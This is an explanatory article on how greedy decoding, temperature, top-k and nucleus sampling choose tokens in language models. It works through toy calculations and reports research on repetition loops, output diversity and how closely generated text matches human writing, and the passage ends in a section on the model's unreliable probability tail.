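# Greedy decoding, temperature and nucleus sampling: effects on diversity, memorisation and likeness to human text

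## How greedy decoding, temperature and nucleus sampling pick the next word

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and computes, for each possible next word or piece of a word, the probability that it comes next. A separate rule, the decoding method, uses these probabilities to choose the continuation. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling methods draw one at random, usually after a temperature setting has narrowed or widened the gaps between the probabilities and a cut-off has removed the least probable candidates. Nucleus sampling is the best known of these cut-offs. Depending on the decoding method, the same model can produce a readable news story, a paragraph that keeps repeating one phrase, or gibberish. The method also affects how closely the output resembles human writing and how much of it repeats the model's training text.

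### From scores to probabilities

The unit that a language model reads and writes is the token, a word or a piece of one. Developers fix the vocabulary before training, typically at some tens of thousands of tokens. At each step the model processes the text so far and outputs one number, a score or "logit", for every token in the vocabulary. Scores can be any size and can be negative, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them:

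P(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σᵤ exp(s(u))

Here s(v) is the score of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every number positive, so every token keeps some probability at every step, however absurd in context. The division makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the full list of them is the next-token distribution. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Only the differences between scores matter, so 103, 102 and 100 would give the same result.

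The probability of a longer text follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Aboulalaâ (2026) calculates in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens, too many to list with a probability for each. With the chain rule, a hundred next-token distributions are enough to work out the probability of any one text.

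Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the scores. Decoding happens afterwards and does not change the weights, but it affects later scores because each chosen token joins the text that the model processes at the next step. One odd choice early on can therefore change the course of the rest of the passage.

### Greedy decoding and the most probable text

Suppose the text so far is "They flew to" and the vocabulary has only five tokens, with these probabilities: "Paris" 0.45, "New" 0.25, "Rome" 0.15, "Cairo" 0.10 and "Oslo" 0.05. A real distribution covers far more tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.

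Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest probability:

next token = argmaxᵥ P(v)

That token is "Paris", so greedy decoding would pick it on every run, even if its probability were 0.26 and the next most likely token's were 0.25.

It is natural to assume that the most probable token at every step adds up to the most probable text, but it need not. Take the example one token further. After "Paris" the sentence could go on in many ways, and the likeliest next token, say "for", has a probability of only 0.30. After "New" there is hardly a choice, and "York" has 0.90. The chain rule gives:

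- "Paris for": 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.135
- "New York": 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225

Greedy decoding picks "Paris" at the first step and so produces a less probable text than "New York". No other opening could beat "New York", since "Rome" starts at 0.15 and each further token can only lower that probability. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) point out in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* that greedy decoding is not guaranteed to find the overall optimum, because each decision is only locally the best.

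Beam search is a partial remedy. At each step it extends the k most probable partial texts by one token and keeps the k best results, ranked by the sum of their tokens' log probabilities. Greedy decoding is the case k = 1. With k = 2, beam search would keep both "Paris" and "New" and find "New York". It can still miss the most probable text, because it may discard an unpromising opening before reaching its strong continuation. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), which introduced nucleus sampling, points out that exact search is intractable for models of this type.

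It is doubtful that anyone would want the single most probable text. Each additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, which favours short texts, and Wiher and colleagues cite research on machine translation in which the most probable output was often an empty string. Some implementations of beam search correct for this by dividing the summed log probabilities by a power of the text's length. Translation systems, whose input largely determines their output, used beam search heavily. According to Aboulalaâ, it had disappeared from chat systems by 2026.

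### Pure sampling

Pure sampling leaves the distribution alone and draws from it:

next token = v, with probability P(v)

Aboulalaâ pictures the draw as a dart thrown at a line of length 1. Each token gets a piece of the line as long as its probability, so in the example the cuts are at 0.45, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95. The computer generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose piece contains it. A draw of 0.78 lands on "Rome".

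Because of the chain rule, drawing one token at a time in this way produces each whole text with exactly the probability that the model gives it. "New York" would come up in 22.5% of runs and "Paris for" in 13.5%. Sampling quickly becomes less likely to reproduce the greedy text as the text gets longer. If the top token had a probability of 0.45 at ten steps in a row, a random draw would match the greedy choice at all ten about once in 2,900 attempts. The most probable sequence can also be untypical. If a weighted coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, but that sequence turns up only about once in 38,000 runs, and an ordinary run has around ninety heads.

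Aboulalaâ uses this to argue for sampling. If a continuation is correct in 45% of contexts like the present one, then the model should write it 45% of the time, and writing it every time over-represents it. The argument seems sound if the model's probabilities match real frequencies, but they match imperfectly. The thousands of improbable tokens at the bottom of the distribution together have too much probability, a fault that Holtzman and colleagues call the unreliable tail. Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, also distorts the distribution by concentrating probability on preferred answers. Pure sampling from a chat model therefore reproduces the post-trained distribution, which may differ from that of ordinary human prose.

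### Temperature

Temperature sampling divides every score by a number T before the softmax:

P′(v) = exp(s(v)/T) / Σᵤ exp(s(u)/T)

This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For T = 0.5 the power is 2. Squaring the five probabilities gives 0.2025, 0.0625, 0.0225, 0.0100 and 0.0025, which sum to 0.30, and dividing by 0.30 gives about 0.675, 0.208, 0.075, 0.033 and 0.008. For T = 2 the power is one half, and taking square roots and rescaling gives about 0.320, 0.238, 0.185, 0.151 and 0.107.

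Temperature changes the odds between tokens. In the original distribution, "Paris" is 9 times as probable as "Oslo". At T = 0.5 it is 81 times as probable, and at T = 2 only 3 times. Pure sampling is the special case T = 1, which leaves the distribution unchanged. As T falls towards 0, the odds grow without limit and the method approaches greedy decoding. At T = 0.1, for example, "Paris" has a probability of 99.7%.

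Ji and colleagues show that temperature can also be read as a price. Suppose that a decoder may choose any distribution q over the vocabulary, and chooses the one that maximises

Σᵥ q(v) s(v) + T × H(q), where H(q) = −Σᵥ q(v) log q(v)

The first term is the average score of the tokens drawn. H is the entropy, which is larger the more evenly q spreads its probability. When T = 0, entropy doesn't count towards the total, so all the probability goes to the top-scoring token, which is greedy decoding. When T is above 0, the solution is exactly the temperature formula. This formula never rules a token out, because entropy rises infinitely steeply near zero probability. Raising a token's probability slightly above zero therefore always improves the total, however low its score. Lowering the temperature makes low-scoring tokens rarer, but excluding them requires a cutoff.

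### Top-k and nucleus sampling

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales the survivors:

P′(v) = P(v) / S if v is among the k most probable tokens, and 0 otherwise

where S is the summed probability of the tokens it keeps. With k = 2 the example leaves "Paris" at 0.45/0.70, about 0.643, and "New" at about 0.357.

Nucleus sampling, or top-p, sets the cut by probability. It goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the running total reaches a threshold p. The tokens up to that point are the nucleus:

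nucleus = the smallest set of top tokens with Σ P(u) ≥ p

P′(v) = P(v) / S if v is in the nucleus, and 0 otherwise

where S is now the total probability of the nucleus. For p = 0.8 the running totals in the example are 0.45, 0.70 and 0.85, so the method keeps three tokens. Dividing by 0.85 gives "Paris" about 0.529, "New" 0.294 and "Rome" 0.176, while "Cairo" and "Oslo" become impossible. The nucleus usually holds slightly more than p, here 0.85, because the token that crosses the line stays in.

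Unlike temperature, the cut does not change the relative odds of the remaining tokens, so "Paris" is still 1.8 times as probable as "New". But it raises the probability of every remaining token, including poor candidates, which Holtzman and colleagues argue is the weakness of a fixed k. Suppose the five probabilities at another step were 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. Top-k with k = 3 would keep three tokens, while nucleus sampling with p = 0.8 would keep one. If the probabilities were 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, top-k would drop two tokens almost as probable as the first, while nucleus sampling would keep four. Holtzman and colleagues report that people usually set p between 0.9 and 1.

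Top-k sampling is the same as greedy decoding when k = 1. Nucleus sampling picks the same token as greedy decoding at any step where the most likely token's probability is at least p. In the example, a threshold of 0.4 would make "Paris" certain.

### Combining them

Most systems that use temperature and a nucleus together apply the temperature first. Aboulalaâ gives the conventional order as temperature, top-k, top-p, then rescaling, and notes that the order matters. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the combined probability of the first two tokens to 0.883, so a nucleus of 0.8 taken afterwards keeps only "Paris" and "New", at about 0.764 and 0.236. In the reverse order, the nucleus is taken from the original probabilities and keeps three tokens, which the temperature then reshapes to about 0.704, 0.217 and 0.078. "Rome" therefore has nearly an 8% chance in the reverse order but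 cannot be chosen when temperature comes first. Ji and colleagues define the combination in this reverse order, and Google Cloud documents its procedure as top-k, then top-p, then temperature. Published settings such as "temperature 0.5, top-p 0.8" are therefore ambiguous unless the order is also given.

The table lists the next-token probabilities after "They flew to". The last column gives the token each method would pick if the random draw were 0.78.

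| Method | Paris | New | Rome | Cairo | Oslo | Draw of 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling (T = 1) | 0.450 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.050 | Rome |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Paris |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.208 | 0.075 | 0.033 | 0.008 | New |
| Temperature 2 | 0.320 | 0.238 | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.107 | Cairo |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.643 | 0.357 | 0 | 0 | 0 | New |
| Nucleus, p = 0.8 | 0.529 | 0.294 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 | New |
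| Temperature 0.5, then nucleus 0.8 | 0.764 | 0.236 | 0 | 0 | 0 | New |

According to Aboulalaâ, chat systems in 2026 usually draw words at random with a temperature and a nucleus cut. Aboulalaâ gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which publishes settings of 0.6 for temperature and 0.95 for p. Users of the leading closed models, however, are losing access to these controls. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they have switched off the model's reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the guide, does not allow. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to omit temperature, top-p and top-k altogether. Google has deprecated the same three settings from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards. Its service ignores them for now and will return an error in future model generations.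 The makers of these models choose the decoding method, so an outsider who wants to compare methods on one model has to work mostly with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Perplexity, n-grams and what they measure

Two tools recur in research on decoding. Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a text is to a given model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) )

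The formula for perplexity averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, flips the sign and undoes the logarithm. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were picking evenly among ten tokens. For the continuation "New York", the two probabilities 0.25 and 0.90 give a perplexity of about 2.1, and for "Paris for" it is about 2.7. "Oslo" followed by a token with probability 0.10 would have a perplexity of about 14.

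When researchers test a model on human writing, a lower perplexity means better prediction. When they measure text that a model has generated, lower is not necessarily better, because dull or looping prose can also have very low perplexity. Holtzman and colleagues argue that a good decoding method should give generated text a perplexity close to that of human text.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. "They flew to New York" contains four 2-grams ("They flew", "flew to", "to New" and "New York") and three 3-grams. Counting n-grams is a simple way to detect repetition. Wiher and colleagues, for instance, divide the number of distinct n-grams in a text by the total number. "The cat sat the cat sat" contains five 2-grams, three of them distinct, so the ratio is 0.6. N-grams can also be compared between two texts, where a long shared n-gram is a sign of copying.

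Discussions of decoding often mix up three properties that require different comparisons. Variety is how much a model's outputs differ from one another and how little each repeats itself, and researchers can measure it without outside text. Measuring likeness to human text requires a sample of human writing, so that researchers can compare perplexity, word frequencies or rates of repetition. Measuring overlap with training data requires the data or a searchable copy, which many developers do not publish.

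Diversity, memorisation and likeness to human text need not go together. A program that picked tokens evenly at random would produce highly varied text that resembled nothing human and rarely matched the training data for more than a few tokens in a row. A model that recited a different training document on each run would produce varied text with the statistics of human writing, but all of it would be copied. A model that kept repeating one sentence of its own invention would produce text with almost no variety and little likeness to human prose, and that text might still overlap very little with the training data. A decoding method that brings the statistics of generated text close to those of human writing could therefore copy either more or less than human writers do, and only a search of the training data can show which.

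## How the decoding method changes repetition and variety

Generated text can lack variety in three ways. A single text may repeat itself, different texts may resemble one another (whether or not they answer the same prompt), and a body of text may use a narrow range of words. These faults can occur separately. For example, a model could write a hundred fluent stories with the same plot without repeating itself within any of them. Another model might repeat one phrase over and over in each text, but a different phrase each time, so that the texts had little in common.

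The usual measure of repetition within texts is the share that end in a loop. Holtzman and colleagues count a passage as looping if a phrase of two or more tokens occurs at least three times at its end. This measure detects verbatim loops but misses texts that repeat a point in different words.

Self-BLEU measures how similar a model's outputs are to one another. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation metric that scores a text by how many of its short n-grams, here up to four tokens long, also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the model's other outputs as the references, so a high score means that the outputs share many phrases. It does not detect when two texts express the same idea in different words, so research on chat models mostly uses measures of meaning instead.

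The Zipf coefficient describes the range of vocabulary. In most large bodies of text the frequency of a word falls with its rank r in the frequency list, roughly as

frequency(r) ∝ 1 / rˢ

where s is the coefficient. At s = 1 the hundredth most common word appears a hundredth as often as the most common one, and at s = 0.93 about one seventy-second as often. A higher coefficient means that the common words take up more of the text.

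### GPT-2 Large in 2019

Holtzman and colleagues applied all three measures to GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million parameters that OpenAI trained on 40 GB of web text. They gave it openings of 1 to 40 tokens from web documents it had not seen in training, and it generated text until it ended the document or reached 200 tokens. They generated 5,000 passages and compared the decoding methods with human text.

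| Source of the text | Ends in a loop | Self-BLEU | Zipf coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 28.94% | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 0.32 | 0.95 |
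| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28% | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 0.28 | 0.93 |

Nearly three quarters of the greedy passages ended in a loop, compared with about 18 in 5,000 for nucleus sampling and 14 in 5,000 for human text. Greedy passages also shared many more phrases with one another. Greedy decoding always continues the same opening in the same way, so its Self-BLEU of 0.50 must come from passages that began differently but still converged on the same wording.

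Other methods also did well on these measures. Top-k sampling with 640 tokens had exactly the human loop rate and the same Self-BLEU as nucleus sampling, and pure sampling looped less often than people do. But pure sampling's text made less sense. One passage, about stranded whales, mentioned what was apparently a species of bird called the "umidauda". None of the three measures detects nonsense, and Holtzman and colleagues also used perplexity and human judgements to argue for nucleus sampling.

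The Zipf coefficient seems the least informative of the three. Beam search scored 0.94, closer to the human score of 0.93 than nucleus sampling was, even though more than a quarter of the beam search passages looped. The loop rate for beam search falls as the beam gets wider, largely because the texts get shorter, so it also needs careful interpretation.

### How a loop sustains itself

Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability the model gave to a phrase rose with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, long or short, including phrases chosen at random.

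Greedy decoding leaves a repetitive loop only if a token outside the loop becomes the most probable, and each repetition makes that less likely. Sampling can escape by chance, but the chance shrinks as the loop's tokens become more probable. If each token in the loop has a probability of 0.9, pure sampling will leave the loop within 20 tokens about 88% of the time. At a probability of 0.999, it will do so about 2% of the time. Nucleus sampling is better at avoiding loops than escaping them because, unlike pure sampling, it always picks the loop's next token once that token's probability reaches the threshold p.

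Later research has looked for the cause of repetition inside the models. Components called induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it, so after "a b c d e c d e c d e" they make "c" more likely. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compares the positions of these heads with those of single neurons that respond to repetition, in Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. In Gemma-2B, both are most common in some of the same layers, which suggests that some of the neurons respond to repetition that the heads have detected.

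Shared layers are weak evidence that the neurons cause repetition. Switching the neurons off substantially reduced repetition in work that *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reviews, which is stronger evidence. But switching them off may also make models worse at learning a task from examples in the prompt, because that uses the same kind of pattern matching.

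### Loops in reasoning models

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that repetition in a model's output correlates with repetition in its training text, and that looping became milder as models grew and their tuning data improved. In the paper's own tests, several ordinary chat models hardly looped at all, but looping returned in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

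In one study, open reasoning models answered problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0, with 20 responses for each combination of problem, model and temperature. A response counted as looping if any run of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperature, and looping fell as the temperature rose. In the low-temperature comparisons, smaller models looped more. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, and QwQ-32B, the model whose output it was trained on, in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B's looping rate was 51% on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest.

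A student model that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning. For example, suppose that at some point the training text takes a step forward with probability 0.7 and goes back to restate something with probability 0.3. If there are five candidates for the step forward and the student can't make out the details that determine the right one, training leads it to give each candidate a probability of 0.14, while the easy backward step keeps its 0.3. Greedy decoding would then move forward on the teacher's distribution but go back every time on the student's. The researchers trained small models on an artificial path-finding task with these probabilities, and the models looped heavily at low temperature.

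They also describe a milder mechanism, in which a model gives slightly more probability to one of several steps that should be equally likely. The same preference recurs in similar situations, so greedy decoding picks that step each time. On one AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly made the same mistake, reached the same contradiction and started again.

Looping depends on the model as well as the decoding method. Pipis and colleagues took the text that OpenThinker3-1.5B had written just before it fell into a loop and had its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue it, also with greedy decoding. QwQ-32B did not get stuck and made substantial progress on the problem. A higher temperature largely removed OpenThinker3-1.5B's loops, but its answers remained longer than QwQ-32B's, so Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap.

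The loops that greedy decoding produces also reduce accuracy. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested six reasoning models, none larger than about 30 billion parameters, on recent problems from AIME and a similar contest. Greedy decoding solved 30.6% of them. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 solved 42.4% at temperature 0.6 and 37.5% at 1.0, but at 1.3 it solved 27.4%, fewer than greedy decoding. Across these problems and a second mathematics set, between 50% and 61% of the greedy traces ended in a loop.

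### Long texts at high temperatures

The GPT-2 passages stopped at 200 tokens. Roush and colleagues' November 2026 study covered 29 open-weight models with 1 to 122 billion parameters. They also had ten models generate texts of 16,000 tokens by disabling the token that ends a text. They split each text into windows of 1,000 tokens and identified the windows in which repeated 32-token runs made up at least half the tokens. They counted a terminal loop if, from some window on, at least 80% of the remaining windows met this criterion.

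At temperature 1, nucleus sampling and four newer cut-off rules ended in a loop in 95% to 100% of texts, as did greedy decoding. Top-k with k = 50 looped in 56% and pure sampling in 41%. These rates are far above the 0.36% reported in 2019, but the definitions differ and, more importantly, so do the text lengths. The pattern makes sense because a cut-off that removes improbable tokens also removes the ways out of an established loop, whereas pure sampling has thousands of steps in which to draw an unlikely token. Forcing every rule to keep at least two candidates made almost no difference at temperature 1, since a second candidate with a probability of one in a million is almost never drawn.

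Preventing models from ending their texts is an artificial test. When the researchers let the models stop and only asked them to continue, up to the same 16,000 tokens, nucleus sampling looped in about 50% of cases. On writing tasks with natural endings, 90% to 93% of the texts generated at temperature 1 were free of loops and coherent throughout, whichever cut-off the researchers used. In ordinary use, then, looping is mostly a problem for small models, reasoning traces and texts that continue past their natural end.

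Raising the temperature to 2 removed the loops that nucleus sampling produced, but it did so by turning the text into what Roush and colleagues call word salad. This happens because temperature is usually applied before the cut-off, and the flatter distribution needs far more tokens to reach the threshold p. At one step of a science-fiction story by Llama-3.1-8B, the nucleus at p = 0.9 contained 4 tokens at temperature 1 and 51,845 at temperature 2. Coding agents were affected most, because a stray character in a single command makes them fail. With nucleus sampling, Qwen3.5-9B fixed 36 of 100 real software issues at temperature 1 and none at temperature 2.

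A rule called top-nσ avoids this. It keeps the tokens whose scores lie within n standard deviations of the highest score. Temperature scales the scores and their spread by the same factor, so it doesn't change which tokens are kept. With top-nσ, the same agent fixed 51 issues at temperature 2. Choosing the candidates before applying the temperature also prevented the collapse under several other rules, but only partly under nucleus sampling, which keeps many unlikely tokens at uncertain steps even at temperature 1. Not every model collapsed, and Gemma-4-31B fixed about half of the issues at temperature 1.5 under every rule.

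A penalty on repeated phrases cut the loop rate at temperature 1 to between 27% and 38%, but it changed the quality scores, which another language model assigned, by at most 0.2 points out of 10. Top-nσ kept its quality at temperature 2 but still looped in 71% of the forced texts.

### Repeated answers to the same prompt

Users of chat models rarely see a loop and more often get the same answer again. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured this with 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as a request for a social media page motto. They collected 50 answers to each request from each model, at temperature 1.0 with a nucleus of 0.9, and reported on 25 models in detail. To compare meaning rather than wording, they converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The cosine similarity of two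 embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have nothing in common.

The average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) repeats the within-model comparison on 38 models with another embedding method and also finds that each model's repeated answers are similar.

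Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison for judging a similarity of 0.8, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a format and a tone. From the answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected, they picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. For example, one answer might call time a river and the other a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question, but some of it remains, since the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

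The critics' own data also show that models give similar answers. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 604 of the 750 answers involved a river. Across twelve such topics, the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805. The critics dispute the interpretation. Nobody has compared these answers with a matched set of human ones, and people have likened time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through a crowdsourcing site, but dropped the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The evidence supports the claim that chat models answer alike under ordinary sampling settings, but it is still unknown whether their answers are more alike than people's would be.

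Most of the loss of diversity seems to happen in post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares base models, which only continue text, with versions that developers had tuned on worked examples of reasoning. The tuned versions' outputs were 62% less diverse in meaning. Changing the base models' sampling settings from temperature 1.0 and a nucleus of 0.7 to temperature 0.6 and a nucleus of 0.95 reduced this diversity by only 11%. The comparison is imperfect because the wider nucleus counteracts the lower temperature, but the gap is large.

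### What a higher temperature adds

Raising the temperature increases variety, and in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) the gains continued up to a temperature of 2.0. But having the model reason in a mixture of languages at 1.0 gave about as much variety as English alone at 2.0, and other experiments suggest that raising the temperature is often a poor way to increase variety.

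Some measures of variety can rise even as the text gets worse. In *DiffSampling*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025) tested MetaMath, a mathematics model built on Llama 2, on 1,000 problems with a nucleus of 0.9. When they raised the temperature from 1.0 to 2.0, a length-adjusted count of distinct n-grams rose from 1.71 to 8.30, but accuracy fell from 91.7% to 30.2% and diversity of meaning also fell.

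*Many Solutions, One Answer (2026)* studies problems with many valid solutions. Raising the temperature by 0.5 cut the share of valid answers by 87 percentage points for one open OLMo model and by 91 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but made no difference for Qwen3-1.7B. Excluding the least likely tokens kept answers valid at higher temperatures, but on one task, randomising how the problem was presented increased the variety of solutions by 27 to 34 points more than this did.

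In one programming study, raising the temperature helped a model solve more problems but produced only limited variety among its solutions. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) tests one base model at twelve temperatures from 0.6 to 3.0 and measures how often at least one of a large batch of attempts passes the tests. The best result, 0.910, came at a temperature of 2.6, and performance fell steeply near 3.0. But the passing programs differed little in structure. They scored 0.175 for structural variety, against 0.264 for a version of the model that the researchers had fine-tuned for variety, and no temperature reached 0.264.

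Extra randomness may also not restore the variety a model has lost. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) finds that an OLMo model's continuations are less varied than those in its training data. Raising the temperature to about 1.9 closed the gap in entropy, but the resulting distribution still did not match the data. A higher temperature evens out all the model's probabilities, sensible or not, so it cannot selectively restore alternatives that training has made improbable.

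Rewording the prompt may increase variety more than changing the decoding method. When Schaeffer and colleagues told their 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, a measure of how many directions the answers spread in rose from 13.8 to 44.8. With the plain prompt, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers they could classify, compared with about 35% with the strongest rewordings. The number of distinct ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4, which could be chance, and they did not test whether the answers were better.

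### Tasks with one right answer

Greedy decoding is a reasonable choice when a question has one correct answer, because variety then has little value. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) show in *Control the Temperature* that high-temperature sampling damages mathematical reasoning at certain sensitive positions, where a wrong token spoils the rest of the answer. They train a small classifier to recognise these positions, then use greedy decoding there and sample at high temperature elsewhere.

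Greedy decoding is often only slightly more accurate than moderate sampling. Franceschelli and Musolesi found that MetaMath solved 95.3% of problems from its own training set with greedy decoding and 91.7% with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 and temperature 1. On GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school maths problems, it solved 66.4% and 65.0% respectively.

Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, gave three models 240 short arithmetic tasks and asked for only the final number. The two instruction-tuned models kept the same accuracy at every setting from greedy decoding to pure sampling at temperature 1.0, about 30% for Mixtral-8x7B and about 12% for Qwen2.5-3B. The one base model, OLMoE-7B, fell from 5.8% to 3.8%, or about five fewer correct answers. Grover attributes the stability to instruction tuning, but a single base model with such low accuracy is little evidence for that.

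These tasks had short solutions, and greedy decoding did well or at least no worse. Roush and colleagues found that it did much worse on the contest problems, which also have one right answer each but on which the models wrote very long traces. The length of the text a model writes before its answer seems to matter more than the number of right answers.

Greedy decoding also has the benefit of giving the same output every time, as long as the software computes identical scores. A single run is then enough, and a developer who changes the prompt can attribute a changed answer to the prompt. Grover ran each task once with greedy decoding and four times at every other setting. The output can still be wrong, and running the model again won't correct it.

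### What developers now recommend

According to Pipis and colleagues, most developers of reasoning models, including those of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops. In its *Gemini 3 prompting guide*, Google Cloud strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. In the 2019 GPT-2 experiments, temperatures below 0.9 also sharply increased repetition.

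The leading closed models no longer accept sampling settings such as temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, Anthropic made this change with Claude Opus 4.7. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* recommends that developers who want more predictable output adjust how much the model reasons or use a schema that prescribes the answer's format. The content can still vary under a schema, so anyone testing such a model has to ask each question several times and report how much the answers differ.

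## Why nucleus sampling comes close to the statistics of human text

With nucleus sampling, GPT-2's passages looped about as rarely as human writing and shared about as many phrases with one another as human passages do. Holtzman and colleagues explain this by arguing that people do not write the text a language model rates as most probable, so a method that searches for that text produces something unlike human prose. They argue that sampling from the whole distribution also fails, because the many thousands of unlikely tokens are individually unreliable and together receive too much probability. Removing those tokens and sampling from the rest should therefore bring the statistics back to roughly human levels.

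"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" uses perplexity as its main evidence. Perplexity measures how improbable a passage is under a language model. The paper uses GPT-2 Large to generate passages with each decoding method, then computes the perplexity of those passages and of human text under the same model. It also reports HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), which is based on how well a classifier can tell human passages from generated ones, given the probability the model assigns to each passage and how typical human judges find it. A score near 1 means that the classifier does little better than guessing.

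| Source of the text | Perplexity | HUSE |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | – |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.19 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.79 |
| **Human writers** | **12.38** | – |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.97 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.94 |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.67 |

### Human writing and the most probable text

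A perplexity of 1.50 means that GPT-2 gave the tokens in the greedy passages a typical probability of about 0.67, compared with about 0.08 for the tokens that people wrote.

Human text has a much lower probability per token than beam search output, so a more thorough search for high-probability sentences would move further away from it. Human writing rarely stays highly predictable for several tokens in a row before a less probable, more informative word appears. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is a basic property of language. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxims of conversation imply that people avoid stating the obvious, and infer that larger models with the same training objective are unlikely to fix the mismatch between high-probability text and human text.

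The conjecture may be right, but the case against greedy decoding doesn't depend on it. Even a perfect model of human writing would have a most probable text, and that text would be untypical, just as a hundred heads in a row is untypical of a coin weighted towards heads, even though it is the most probable sequence. When a passage can reasonably continue in more than one way, greedy decoding will differ from human prose, however good the model.

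### The unreliable tail

The case for cutting the tail, by contrast, depends on the model. If a model's probabilities were exactly right, its pure samples and human text would come from the same distribution and have the same average perplexity. GPT-2's pure samples had a perplexity of 22.73, compared with 12.38 for human text, so the model gave unlikely tokens too much probability. Holtzman and colleagues also found that pure sampling slightly overused rare words.

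Aboulalaâ traces the fault to the training objective. Training minimises

D(P̂ ‖ P) = Σₓ P̂(x) log( P̂(x) / P(x) )

where P̂ stands for the frequencies in the training text and P for the model's probabilities. If something occurs in the training text and the model gives it a tiny probability, the penalty is large. Something that never occurs has P̂(x) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. Probability placed there costs the model only because less is left for everything else, and that cost is small. Suppose a model puts 3% of its probability on absurd tokens at each step and scales down the rest to 97%. Its perplexity on human text then rises by only about 3%, for example from 12.0 to 12.4.

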